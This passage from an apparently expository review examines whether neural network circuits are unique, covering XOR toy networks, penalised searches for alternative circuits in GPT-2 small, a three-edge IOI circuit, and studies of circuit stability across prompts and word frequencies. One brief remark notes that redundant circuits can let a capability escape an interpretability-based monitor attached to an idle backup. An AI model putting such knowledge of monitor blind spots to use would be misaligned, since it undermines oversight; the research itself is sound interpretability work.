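Task complexity strongly predicted how many redundant circuits a network had. With simpler tasks, the networks had more of them, even though they collapsed to one causal pathway. Both can happen because a circuit can contain edges that do nothing. Suppose that in the network with 18 edges, a single pathway of 7 edges produces the output and the other 11 have no effect. Any subset of those 11 can be added to the pathway without changing the output, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 perfect circuits that all contain the same mechanism.

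The number of perfect circuits can therefore greatly overstate the number of ways a network can do a task. Showing real redundancy requires circuits that still differ after their useless edges are removed, or at least circuits where neither contains the other. The second criterion is weaker, because two such circuits may share the edges that matter and differ only in useless ones.

### Two candidates in one network

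*Which Circuit is it?*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong under the name unruly abstractions, tries to choose between the candidates. Its main network has two hidden layers of two neurons each and computes XOR. The neurons use the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network outputs a logit, which counts as 1 if positive and 0 if negative.

The author describes each circuit by a node mask, which lists the neurons to keep, and an edge mask, which lists the connections to keep between them. Several node masks gave perfect circuits, and in many pairs neither circuit contained the other. Some perfect circuits had the same number of edges in different arrangements, so counting edges was not enough to choose between them. To keep the comparison manageable, the author represented each node mask by its most complete edge variant and put off comparing the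 variants. The two leading candidates were node masks 34 and 44.

The series presents this as a test with a known right answer because XOR is fully understood, but that answer covers only the function the network computes. Nobody designed the trained network's internal mechanism, so nobody knows independently whether #34 or #44 describes it better. The contest can therefore show which tests separate the two circuits, but not whether a test's result is correct.

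### Comparing outputs

The simplest test compares only the outputs of the circuit and the full network. A circuit is observationally faithful over a set of inputs if the two outputs match on every input in the set. Circuits #34 and #44 both pass this test on the four standard inputs.

Four inputs are a weak test, so the author added small random noise to them. All the circuits then sometimes disagreed with the full network. Circuit 34 agreed slightly more often on whether the answer was 0 or 1, although its logits seemed to follow the network's less closely near the input (0, 0).

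The author then tried inputs far outside the training data, for instance changing (0, 1) to (0, 10), for which the right answer should still be 1. These inputs did not separate #34 and #44 either.

The amount of noise in training affected the results. The main network was trained on inputs with added noise (standard deviation 0.2), so it learned something about the region around each of the four points. A second network, trained with almost no noise, was right at the four points but behaved erratically between and beyond them. Its circuits differed more from one another, but their ranking depended on the test. Circuit #44 was more robust to noise than another candidate, #47, but did worse far from the training data. Some circuits did better than the full network under noise, which is a warning sign because a circuit that corrects the network's mistakes is not reproducing its behaviour.

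The series concludes that testing a wider range of inputs cannot, in principle, show which circuit the model uses, because a still wider range is always possible. This is a fair point about circuits that happen to agree on every input tested so far. Even if a circuit matched on every possible input, it could still be an unused backup.

### Changing single neurons

The next test sets a neuron to a new value. If the neuron belongs to the circuit, making the same change in the circuit and in the full network should change both outputs in the same way. If the neuron lies outside the circuit, changing it in the full network should leave the output the same. In both cases, the new value is either one the neuron normally takes or one far outside that range.

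| Neuron changed | Values in the normal range | Values far outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | #34 follows the network slightly better than #44 | Most circuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | Both pass | Both fail |

Circuit #34 has the better average over the four cases, but the author considers the gap too small to decide between the two circuits. The average is also hard to interpret. Most circuits pass when the extreme values are inside the circuit, probably because tanh is almost flat at such values, so large differences in a neuron's input hardly change its output. When the extreme values are outside the circuit, every candidate fails. The lead of #34 therefore comes mainly from the one remaining case in which the two circuits differ, and weighting all four cases equally is an arbitrary choice.

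The paper treats the failures outside the circuit as evidence that the boundary between the circuit and the rest of the network is not clean. That is true under extreme conditions, but the failures are weak evidence about ordinary operation, because any neuron connected to the output can change the answer if its value is pushed far enough. At normal values, neurons outside the circuits had little effect, which is better evidence that they don't matter. It is still not conclusive, since changing one neuron at a time can miss an OR gate.

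### Swapping the circuit and its surroundings

The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, treats the whole circuit as one component and everything else in the network as its environment. Its test patches activations between a clean run and a corrupted run, and scores the circuit on sufficiency, necessity, completeness and independence.

The post's wording makes some of these tests hard to tell apart. The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted environment. The first checks whether the clean answer comes back, and the second checks whether it survives. If the circuit and environment both had fixed values, these would be the same experiment and always give the same score. The same is true of the necessity and completeness tests, which both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean environment.

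The natural way to make sense of the difference is that each experiment fixes only the part it patches, while the other part recomputes:

| Score | Part held at stored values | Part that recomputes | The circuit scores well if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Circuit, from the clean run | Environment, on the corrupted input | the clean answer returns |
| Necessity | Circuit, from the corrupted run | Environment, on the clean input | the clean answer disappears |
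| Completeness | Environment, from the clean run | Circuit, on the corrupted input | the clean answer does not return |
| Independence | Environment, from the corrupted run | Circuit, on the clean input | the clean answer survives |

On this reading, independence is harder to achieve than sufficiency. Sufficiency has the usual limitation of denoising, because the circuit's clean values may already depend on neurons outside it. For independence, the circuit must recompute its values while everything around it is corrupted, so it cannot rely on clean input from those neurons.

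Completeness here is close to Yu and colleagues' definition, which requires the model to fail once the circuit is removed. A low score means the environment's clean values can restore the answer even when the circuit runs on the wrong input.

On the four standard inputs, several circuits had perfect sufficiency and several had perfect necessity, so neither score singled out one circuit. Circuit #34 alone had the highest completeness, and it also had the highest independence. The tests that distinguished #34 from the others patched the environment rather than the circuit.

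This is the strongest evidence in the series for #34. If a circuit can produce the answer on its own, and nothing outside it can, then no other circuit could be producing the answer instead. However, the post reports that #34 had the highest scores, which is weaker than showing that no other route exists.

A circuit's size also affects its scores. If the circuit is the entire network, its environment is empty, and it passes all four tests automatically. Adding neurons to a circuit removes them from the environment, which leaves less outside the circuit that could restore or disturb the answer. Completeness and independence therefore tend to favour larger circuits, and a higher score is most informative when the circuits being compared are of similar size. These scores are useful for finding out whether a circuit has left something out, but much less useful for finding out whether it contains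 something the network doesn't use.

### The edges remain undecided

After choosing #34, the author returned to its edge variants, which keep the same neurons but different connections between them. The leading variants all had the same four scores, although in some pairs, again, neither variant contained the other. The comparison had narrowed down the neurons but had not determined how they are connected.

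One likely reason is that the tests swap the values of neurons. Two variants with the same neurons divide the network into the same circuit and environment, so swapping neuron values gives the same result for both. The author suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit here. That may be too pessimistic, because edge patching, which Hanna and colleagues use in language models, is also based on activations and could distinguish variants that node patching cannot. It might still fail to distinguish them if the connections are also redundant.

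The post proposes working next in parameter space, explaining the network through its weights instead of the values that pass through it. By late March 2026, the series had four posts, none of them on this topic. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, split a language model's weights into simpler subcomponents and study how these interact to produce the output on a particular input, which gives a different kind of circuit. They say that more work is needed to understand how networks use their parameters. It is not yet known whether such circuits would be unique for XOR or for a language task.

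### Do these results matter for language models?

A circuit in a network with four hidden neurons trained on XOR needs only four right answers to be perfect, because XOR has only four possible inputs. There are 16 possible patterns of answers to four yes-or-no questions, so if all were equally likely, one circuit in 16 would pass by luck. XOR is harder to produce by accident than most patterns, but the test is still very weak. Studies of language models use hundreds or thousands of prompts and often compare logits as well as answers, which should eliminate many accidental matches.

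On the other hand, larger networks also have more candidates, since each additional edge doubles the number of possible subsets. Méloux and colleagues found more valid explanations in larger networks. Extra prompts help only if they test something new, and many may not. The IOI sentences come from 15 templates, and a circuit that handles "Mary" and "John" will probably handle many other pairs of names in the same way.

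A method that fails in a very small network could still work in a larger one. A criterion that is too weak for four inputs could work well with ten thousand varied ones, just as a statistical method that is reliable on large samples can give misleading results on a small one. The series therefore goes too far in arguing that a method that fails even once in its small networks is broken, whatever it does in a larger model. It bases this argument on small networks being the easiest possible setting, since every circuit can be listed and the function is known.

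A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. If perfect faithfulness does not single out one circuit in a network small enough to check every alternative, then anyone who relies on it in a language model should explain why it would work there. More varied inputs could be a reason, but that needs evidence. The evidence so far is not encouraging, because Chen and colleagues have found faithful circuits with very little overlap in pretrained language models too.

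We can learn much less from the small networks about how often redundancy occurs in language models, or how many redundant circuits a model uses at once. The number of circuits found for XOR depends on the network's width, the task and the padding edges. None of these carries over to a transformer, which has attention heads and a residual stream.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss three responses to their results. Researchers could make the criteria stricter, for example by requiring closer causal agreement between the algorithm and the network, or by combining several kinds of test. They could accept that some explanations will never be unique, as in other sciences where several valid theories coexist. Or they could stop requiring uniqueness where they don't need it.

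The last, pragmatic response is that if the aim is to predict or control what a model does, any explanation that achieves this may be good enough. An engineer who wants to know whether a network will output 1 on the input (0, 1) can use either #34 or #44, since both give the right answer. But Méloux and colleagues add that non-identifiability becomes a problem if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding.

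Whether an explanation is adequate also depends on whether it is used for prediction or control. In the made-up XOR circuit, "*p* and not *q*" and "*p* XOR *q*" give the same output for every ordinary input, so either can be used to predict it. But they give different outputs when someone activates *q* alone, so only one is adequate for control. Explanations that match on familiar inputs may also make different predictions on new ones. In the network trained with almost no noise, circuits that were perfect on the four standard inputs behaved very differently on other inputs.

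In a model with redundant circuits, knowing one faithful circuit is not enough to delete a capability. It may not be enough to monitor the capability either, because a monitor attached to an idle backup circuit would miss the computation.

If two circuits both contribute to the answer, a correct explanation includes both, so uniqueness is not quite the right standard for deciding which circuit a model uses.

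## Searches for alternative circuits in pretrained language models

A language model has too many possible circuits to list, so researchers have to search for a second one. Repeating the same search helps only a little, because it can choose the same edges again. Chen and colleagues therefore penalized the reuse of those edges. They wanted to test the assumption that a model carries out each task through a single mechanism, or nearly so, which they call functional anisotropy. Most of their experiments use GPT-2 small.

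### Penalising reuse

Chen and colleagues' search builds on DiscoGP, a method by Yu and colleagues that learns which edges to keep and sets the rest to zero. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) introduced the word "sheaf" for a circuit that still does its task when the other edges are set to zero. Chen and colleagues also use the word, but say their findings apply to circuits in general.

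For each edge *e*, the search learns a number *l*(*e*). The sigmoid function σ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1, which indicates how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. During training, the search adds random noise to *l*(*e*) and then rounds the result to keep or drop. The first circuit, *R*, comes from an ordinary run. The next run minimises

*L* = *L*(fidelity) + *λ*ₛ · *L*(sparsity) + *λ*꜀ · *L*(completeness) + *λ*ₒ · *L*(overlap),

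where the *λ* values set the weight of each term. The first three terms are DiscoGP's own training objective. Its sparsity term is the average of σ(*l*(*e*)) over all edges, so every edge the circuit keeps has a cost. The new overlap term adds up σ(*l*(*e*)) for the edges in *R* only, and divides by the number of edges in the model.

The overlap term adds a penalty for reusing edges from *R*. The penalty for keeping a new edge is *λ*ₛ, while the penalty for keeping an edge from *R* is *λ*ₛ + *λ*ₒ (both divided by the number of edges). The search can still reuse an edge from *R* if dropping it would hurt fidelity or completeness by more than the added penalty. The method therefore favors circuits with fewer edges from *R*, but does not require them to work without any.

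### Two circuits for the same sentences

Chen and colleagues tested the method on IOI sentences that GPT-2 small completes correctly. They measured accuracy, the share of sentences on which the circuit gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. The full model scores 100% on these sentences, and guessing would score 50%.

The search found two circuits, A with 1,158 edges and B with 1,289, each about 4% of the model. Both scored 100%. Of the 2,351 edges in either circuit, 96 (4.1%) were in both, mostly in the early layers.

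The same search worked on other tasks. The table shows five of the nine tasks that Chen and colleagues report. The last column gives the overlap between two circuits found by ordinary runs that differed only in their random starting values.

| Task | Example, with right and wrong answer | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap with penalty | Overlap without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "… John gave a drink to": Mary / John | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% |
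| Gender agreement | "Margaret is describing": herself / himself | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% |
| Number agreement | "Ruth wasn't discussing": herself / themselves | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% |
| Determiner and noun | "This woman sees these": eyes / eye | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% |
| Docstring | Name the next variable in a description of Python code | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% |

With the penalty, A and B have an overlap of 4%. Two random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, an overlap of 1.9%, so A and B share about twice as many edges as expected by chance. For docstrings, the overlap is several times the chance level. Chen and colleagues slightly exaggerate when they describe the overlap with the penalty as close to chance, but 4% is still very low for two circuits that give the same answers.

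Without the penalty, the overlap is at least about ten times the chance level. Chen and colleagues warn that a researcher who gets 20% overlap from two runs of a search may think the result is stable when the search has missed the alternatives. But the search may also keep finding the same edges because they are more useful than others. Circuits found with the penalty are slightly less accurate on some tasks, which fits this explanation.

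The two IOI circuits look much more alike in their nodes than in their edges. A contains 68% of the model's nodes and B contains 73%. The overlap between these sets is 64%, compared with about 54% expected by chance. The circuits differ mainly in how they connect the nodes, and neither is confined to a small region of the model.

### What twenty circuits have in common

Chen and colleagues then repeated the penalised search until they had 20 circuits for IOI. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they used 7,382 edges, or 23% of the model's edges, but only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, compared with 20 when the search had no penalty. Chen and colleagues therefore reject the idea that searches converge on a common core.

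The 11 shared edges can equally be read as evidence for such a core. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, since the expected number is around 10⁻²⁶. The number of shared edges also fell to 11 at the sixteenth circuit and stayed there through the twentieth, even though the penalty discouraged reuse. These 11 edges scored over 90% when Chen and colleagues set everything else to zero.

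The roughly 900 other edges in each circuit therefore add less than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Two circuits of average size that shared only the 11 edges would have an overlap of 0.6%, even though those edges account for most of the accuracy. Padding edges in small networks can similarly make one mechanism look like thousands of circuits. Chen and colleagues concede in an appendix that the shared edges may be "essentially indispensable" and that the extra edges may be partly noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues, one of whom also worked on this study, have since questioned whether structural differences between circuits indicate different mechanisms.

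This argument is limited because accuracy only measures which of two names a circuit scores higher. The other edges might contribute a lot to how much higher it scores the right one.

The evidence from a second model, Pythia-160M, is less clear. Its 20 penalised IOI circuits shared 39 edges, but they averaged only 80% accuracy and used 6.8% of the model's edges. They are larger and less accurate than the GPT-2 circuits, so they are weaker examples of alternative ways to do the task.

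### The same test with other search methods

To check that the result was not peculiar to DiscoGP, Chen and colleagues also tried three other methods, without an overlap penalty. With ACDC, they kept the threshold fixed and changed only the order in which it tests the attention heads within each layer, which should not matter if there is one right circuit. With Edge Pruning, they changed the random seed and compared two training targets. One target was the full model's probabilities for every token, and the other was only the right answer to the task. These are the results for IOI:

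| Method | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, interchange ablation | 353 | 90.8% | 174 | 608 |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 87.5% | 302 | 6,951 |
| Edge Pruning, all token probabilities | 499 | 97.0% | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning, right answer only | 320 | 98.7% | 35 | 644 |

OR gates in the model would explain ACDC's sensitivity to order. The effect is weaker under interchange ablation, where about half of an average circuit appears in every run, than under zero ablation, where only 14% does. DiscoGP also uses zero ablation, which, according to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), limits direct comparison between its circuits and those of other methods. Some of the variety that Chen and colleagues found may therefore come from how they removed edges.

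The training target affected overlap just as much. When Edge Pruning required circuits to match all the token probabilities, the least similar pair overlapped by 34%. When circuits only had to produce the right answer, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. Chen and colleagues consider the higher figure misleading, because a circuit that matches every probability has to keep edges unrelated to the task. That may be true, but a circuit that reproduces more of the model's behaviour is also more likely to work the way the model does. Requiring only the right answer admits more circuits, including ones that reach it differently from the model.

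The evidence from edge attribution patching (EAP) is the weakest. Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts and found that the more edges they kept, the less the resulting circuits overlapped. But these circuits did poorly on the IOI task, so the experiment shows that EAP ranks edges unreliably and doesn't show that there are several good circuits.

### A circuit with three edges

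Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues tested every smaller combination and found a circuit of only three edges that scores 86.7% on its own:

1. from the input to MLP 0, the MLP in the first layer;
2. from MLP 0 to the value of attention head 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10, counting both from 0);
3. from head 10.7 to the output.

A head's query and key determine which positions it attends to, and its value determines what it passes on from them. The circuit includes an edge into the value but none into the query or the key.

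Chen and colleagues then removed these edges from the full model and left everything else running:

| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Edge 1 | 99.9% |
| Edge 2 | 99.9% |
| Edge 3 | 99.8% |
| Edges 2 and 3 | 31.6% |
| Edges 1 and 3 | 31.4% |
| Edges 1 and 2 | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single one of the three edges is indispensable. This is true of the full model but not of the isolated circuit, where the three edges form a single chain. Removing any of them leaves no path from the input to the output, so the circuit produces the same output for every sentence.

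The results for pairs are hard to explain. The edges must also matter through the rest of the model, because if only the chain mattered, one cut would block the signal and do as much damage as two. An effect outside the chain is easy to imagine for edge 1, because many later components read the output of MLP 0. It is much harder to imagine for edges 2 and 3, which both belong to head 10.7. Removing edge 3 stops the head from writing directly to the output and lowers performance by 0.2 points. Removing edge 2 changes what the head writes and lowers performance by 0.1 points, but removing both edges lowers it by 68 points.

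After both cuts, head 10.7 can affect the answer only through the few components that come after it. One of these is head 11.10, the other negative name mover, and *Copy Suppression* attributes up to half of head 10.7's indirect effect to the path through it. Even so, for the two cuts together to do so much damage, the altered signal would have to badly disrupt the later components, and the same signal, sent directly to the output, would have to cancel nearly all of that harm. This is possible but would be a strange coincidence, so the table's results should be replicated before anyone relies on them.

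An accuracy of 31% is also well below chance. The damaged model ranks the repeated name above the correct one in more than two thirds of the sentences, so it has not simply lost the information about names.

### How three edges could solve the task

Head 10.7 is an unlikely component of a circuit that finds the right name. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists it as a negative name mover, a type of head that Wang and colleagues found pushes the model away from the right answer.

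The circuit's structure suggests why the head helps when it runs alone. The following explanation is an inference that Chen and colleagues do not report testing.

With no edges into its query or key, the head receives the same uninformative input to both at every position, so it should attend equally to every word. Its value still receives information about each word from MLP 0. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified the head, from its weights alone, as one that suppresses names. If the head attends equally to every word and suppresses the names it attends to, it will suppress a name that occurs twice about twice as much as one that occurs once.

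In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the head would lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary", the right answer, with the higher score. The circuit would solve the task by counting names, without identifying which one to copy. Some names may be easier to suppress than others, which could explain the 13% of sentences it gets wrong.

A head that suppresses the repeated name is plausible. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found one in GPT-2 medium, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, that does this when the model runs normally, and it helps the model. In the intact GPT-2 small, however, the head attends mainly to "Mary" and makes the correct name less likely, while in the isolated circuit it would mainly make the wrong name less likely. The circuit would then be sufficient for the task because the ablation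 had disabled the head's attention.

This explanation would be easy to check. If it is right, the head should attend uniformly in the three-edge circuit, and the circuit should not systematically favor either of two names that each occur once.

### One name order at a time

The three edges are much harder to do without as a group. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy on IOI fell to 52.3%, about chance. New searches that banned the edges from the start found no circuit that scored above 80%.

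In an IOI sentence, the right name can come first, as in the example above, or second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". With the three edges still banned, Chen and colleagues found good circuits again only when they split the task by order and searched on each order separately. They describe these circuits, which have less than 3.5% of the model's edges, as highly functional. They conclude that the three edges seem indispensable only because researchers treat IOI as one task.

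But splitting the task may also make it easier. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can answer by position without detecting that the other name is repeated. This is also an inference, but GPT-2 small has the information such a circuit would need. According to the summary of the IOI circuit in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, the model uses a positional signal to steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

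A circuit that always picks the first name would score 100% on one order, 0% on the other and 50% on an equal mix, so it would not be a circuit for IOI. The counting explanation fits this pattern well, because the repeated name occurs twice in either order. The three edges could then be valuable because they work for both orders.

Running each single-order circuit on the other order would settle the question. A score near zero would mean the circuit answers by position, and a high score would mean it is an alternative way to find the name that isn't repeated. Without that test, the single-order circuits are not good evidence that the model can do IOI without the three edges.

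### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also use a theorem with four premises to argue that alternative circuits should be common. Under their distributive dense circuit hypothesis, a model contains several faithful circuits for a given task, and these circuits share few edges.

1. The model adds up the contributions of its edges, and removing an edge sets its contribution to zero. The proof leaves out layer normalisation.
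2. The full model's top token leads every other token by at least a margin *γ*, and the circuit's logits differ from the full model's by at most *δ*, which is less than *γ*/2.
3. The effect of the edges on the logits is approximately linear, so a circuit's effect is the sum of the separate effects of its edges.
4. There are two sets of edges, *E*(A) and *E*(B), with little overlap, whose summed effects differ by at most *δ* on every prompt.

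The two sets are therefore circuits with little overlap and the same accuracy as the full model. If the right token leads by 3 and no logit moves by more than 1, the right token still leads by at least 1, so the answer stays the same.

The theorem's premises already contain its conclusion. The fourth premise assumes that two matching sets with little overlap exist, and the second assumes that the circuits stay close to the full model. The theorem therefore proves that if a model contains two such sets, both will give the right answers, but it does not prove that any model contains them.

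The proof also includes a counting argument meant to show why such sets should exist. If all possible combined effects are divided into small cells of width *δ* and there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their effects are nearly equal. If there are enough circuits per cell, two of them will also have little overlap.

The argument has two problems. First, circuits in the same cell match each other but may not match the full model. Two circuits can be wrong in the same way, as almost all random sets of edges presumably are.

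Second, the number of cells at least doubles with every logit on every prompt. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one prompt allows for at least 2⁵⁰²⁵⁷ cells, while the model's 32,491 edges form only 2³²⁴⁹¹ subsets. The counting bound therefore cannot guarantee a match on all logits for even one prompt. The bound is more useful if one tracks only the difference between the logits of two names, and real prompts are similar enough that the effects probably occupy far fewer cells than the bound allows. Matching circuits may well exist in GPT-2, but the counting argument does not prove that they do.

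The linearity premise is also doubtful, because these experiments set about 97% of the edges to zero, which is a very large change to a non-linear model. Linear estimates poorly predicted the effects of patching even single edges in the small model that Syed and colleagues checked.

### Were the circuits active in the intact model?

Chen and colleagues think several circuits for the same task are "present and active during standard model operation". They contrast these circuits with backup heads, which contribute little until part of the model is ablated. If they are right, GPT-2 small would resemble the model in which two routes both add to the answer.

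Their main experiments cannot show this, because they ran each circuit with every other edge set to zero. A search that optimises for success under ablation can find working circuits even in networks with random weights, which have never learned the task.

Some of their other results count against the claim. When they removed circuit A from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained. If B had been an independent second route that was already producing the answer, it should have kept the model working. Removing B instead also lowered accuracy to 46%. Each circuit is sufficient on its own, yet removing either one makes the model fail, which could not happen if the two were independent routes.

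One possible reason is that B depends on some of the 96 edges it shares with A. This is plausible because the removal table shows that removing just two of the three special edges from the full model brings it down to 31%. Any circuit that contains two of these edges could then pass DiscoGP's completeness test, whatever its other thousand edges do. The other possible reason is that B works only when the rest of the model is switched off, because other components interfere with it.

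The single-order circuits provide evidence of such interference. They exclude the three special edges, so removing one of these circuits leaves the three-edge chain intact. By itself, the chain scores 86.7% on an equal mix of the two orders, so it must score at least 73% on each. But when a single-order circuit was removed and the rest of the model was left running, accuracy was only 48% for one order and 49% for the other.

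A better test of A and B would remove only the 1,062 edges that are in A but not in B. If the model still answered correctly, B's edges could support the task together with the model's other components. Finding out whether the model already used B's edges would also require measuring what they contribute when A is intact.

### A search that found no alternative

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for backup circuits in a different way and found none. The model's task is to continue a sentence with a suitable kind of noun. A person such as "engineer" is likely after "The bridge was inspected by the", whereas a thing such as "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". The score is the average logit of at least 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

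They studied GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In each, they used EAP-IG to rank the edges and chose the smallest tested circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. This circuit contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models. They then removed the circuit by giving its edges the values from the opposite sentence, and reran the whole search on the remaining edges. They also repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges.

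| Model | Faithfulness of the whole model without the top 20 edges | Best new circuit without the top 20 edges | Best new circuit without the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

None of the new circuits came close to doing the task. The top 20 edges were also much more important than other highly ranked edges. When Punzo and colleagues removed other groups of 20 edges from the top 200, faithfulness never fell below 0.58.

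This result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues because the two searches tested different things. Chen and colleagues penalized old edges but let the search keep the ones most needed, while Punzo and colleagues removed the old edges. The first two columns of the table show that the entire remaining model already fails without the top 20 edges, so the second search had little left to find and adds almost nothing to the removal test.

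The failure also does not show that the model has only one route. Several routes can depend on the same early edge, so removing it disables them all. The animacy circuits probably contain such a bottleneck, since the connection from the input to MLP 0 ranks among the most important in all four models. That connection is also the first edge in the three-edge IOI circuit. A model could have several redundant circuits after this edge and still fail Punzo and colleagues' test. They point out that their search could have missed a backup that is spread over many edges or needs a different search objective.

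When Chen and colleagues banned the three special edges outright, they similarly found no good circuit for the full IOI task. In both studies, the model depends on a small group of edges that a search cannot replace. Chen and colleagues also show that one can build many different circuits around such a group, at least if circuits are judged only on accuracy and everything outside the circuit is set to zero. Running the penalised search on the animacy task, with the bottleneck left in place, could test whether that task allows this too.

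## Comparing circuits found from different inputs and repeated runs

Chen and colleagues obtained dissimilar circuits by penalising overlap, but circuits also differ when a researcher draws new prompts, rewords them or repeats the search. This may be because the model processes the inputs differently or has several ways to compute the answer, or the search may be noisy. Measuring overlap cannot distinguish these explanations, so recent studies also test whether one circuit can replace another.

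### How much depends on the sample

Most searches score each edge on many prompts and keep the edges with the highest averages. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) therefore treat a circuit as a statistical estimate in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. When they measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. For EAP's estimates of these effects, it often exceeded the mean.

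They then ran EAP-IG on 100 random resamples of the same prompts. Pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by an average of 56% across three models and three tasks. When they reworded the prompts instead, the average overlap was 80%. They left one task out of the rewording test, so the higher overlap does not show that rewording changes the circuit less than resampling does.

The search settings mattered even more. On a task where the model must name a year later than the one in the prompt, changing two EAP-IG settings left an overlap of 8.6% between the circuits found in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. However, the circuits in this comparison were often poor. On IOI they had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their variety is weak evidence of how many good circuits the model contains. Méloux and colleagues point out that instability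 does not prove non-identifiability, since more data or better estimates might reduce the instability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap across at least 100 resamples is above 0.8.

Part of the instability comes from EAP-IG's scoring formula, which applies one average gradient to the whole change in an edge's activation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and adds up the results. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first step and 0.1 in the second, and the gradients are 1 and 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 3, giving the edge a score of 3. CEAP gives it 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, because the steep gradient applies to only a tenth of the change. Across random samples of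 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, at similar faithfulness.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used a pure copying task, in which a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one frequency band in the model's training text, so the task is the same whether the words are rare or common.

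The experiment used four bands and a control condition that samples words by their natural frequency. It ran ACDC with interchange ablation on five Pythia models, with three fresh sets of prompts per condition, which gave 75 circuits. In the four larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing any of the 75 reduced accuracy to below 0.5%.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
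|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The band had a reliable but very small effect on which edges ACDC kept. Two circuits from the same band differed almost as much as two from different bands, especially in the larger models.

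The last two columns come from a transfer test. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges specific to one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others. The added edges helped almost as much on the other conditions, while the same number of random edges added at most 3 points. If the edges specific to rare words, for example, did something special for rare words, they should have helped mainly there.

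The edges kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to interchange ablation because it disappeared under zero ablation. Only Pythia-160M strongly supports this, since its edges still added 12.7 points on all bands under zero ablation. In the three largest models, zero ablation reduced the gains to less than half a point, so an advantage could hardly have appeared.

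The gains are surprisingly large. In every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole difference in accuracy between the starting set and the full circuit. Yet the same study reports that edges found in only one condition add a negligible amount once more widely shared edges are present. These results can both be true if the two kinds of edges can substitute for each other. Or the test may have added all of the circuit's remaining edges. It would then be useful evidence that whole circuits work across bands, but we would learn nothing from it about the condition-specific edges.

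### The shared core

The edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. When Bayat Makou and colleagues included every edge found in at least three conditions, they closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model with more than 70M parameters.

Interchangeable edges could explain why the majority rule works so much better than the strict rule. Suppose either of two edges is enough and each search picks one at random. The chance that all five searches pick the same edge is 1 in 16, so the strict rule, which requires an edge to appear in all five circuits, usually drops both. The majority rule always keeps one, because one of the two must appear in at least three of the five circuits.

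The shared edges also make sense as a mechanism because they include most of the heads that researchers already associate with copying. Some of these heads attend to the previous word. Others, called induction heads, use that information to find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what followed it.

### Swapping activations between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the circuits. They ran the full model on two prompts from different bands, copied the residual stream at the last position from the first run into the second, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. In models above 70M parameters, it did so at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

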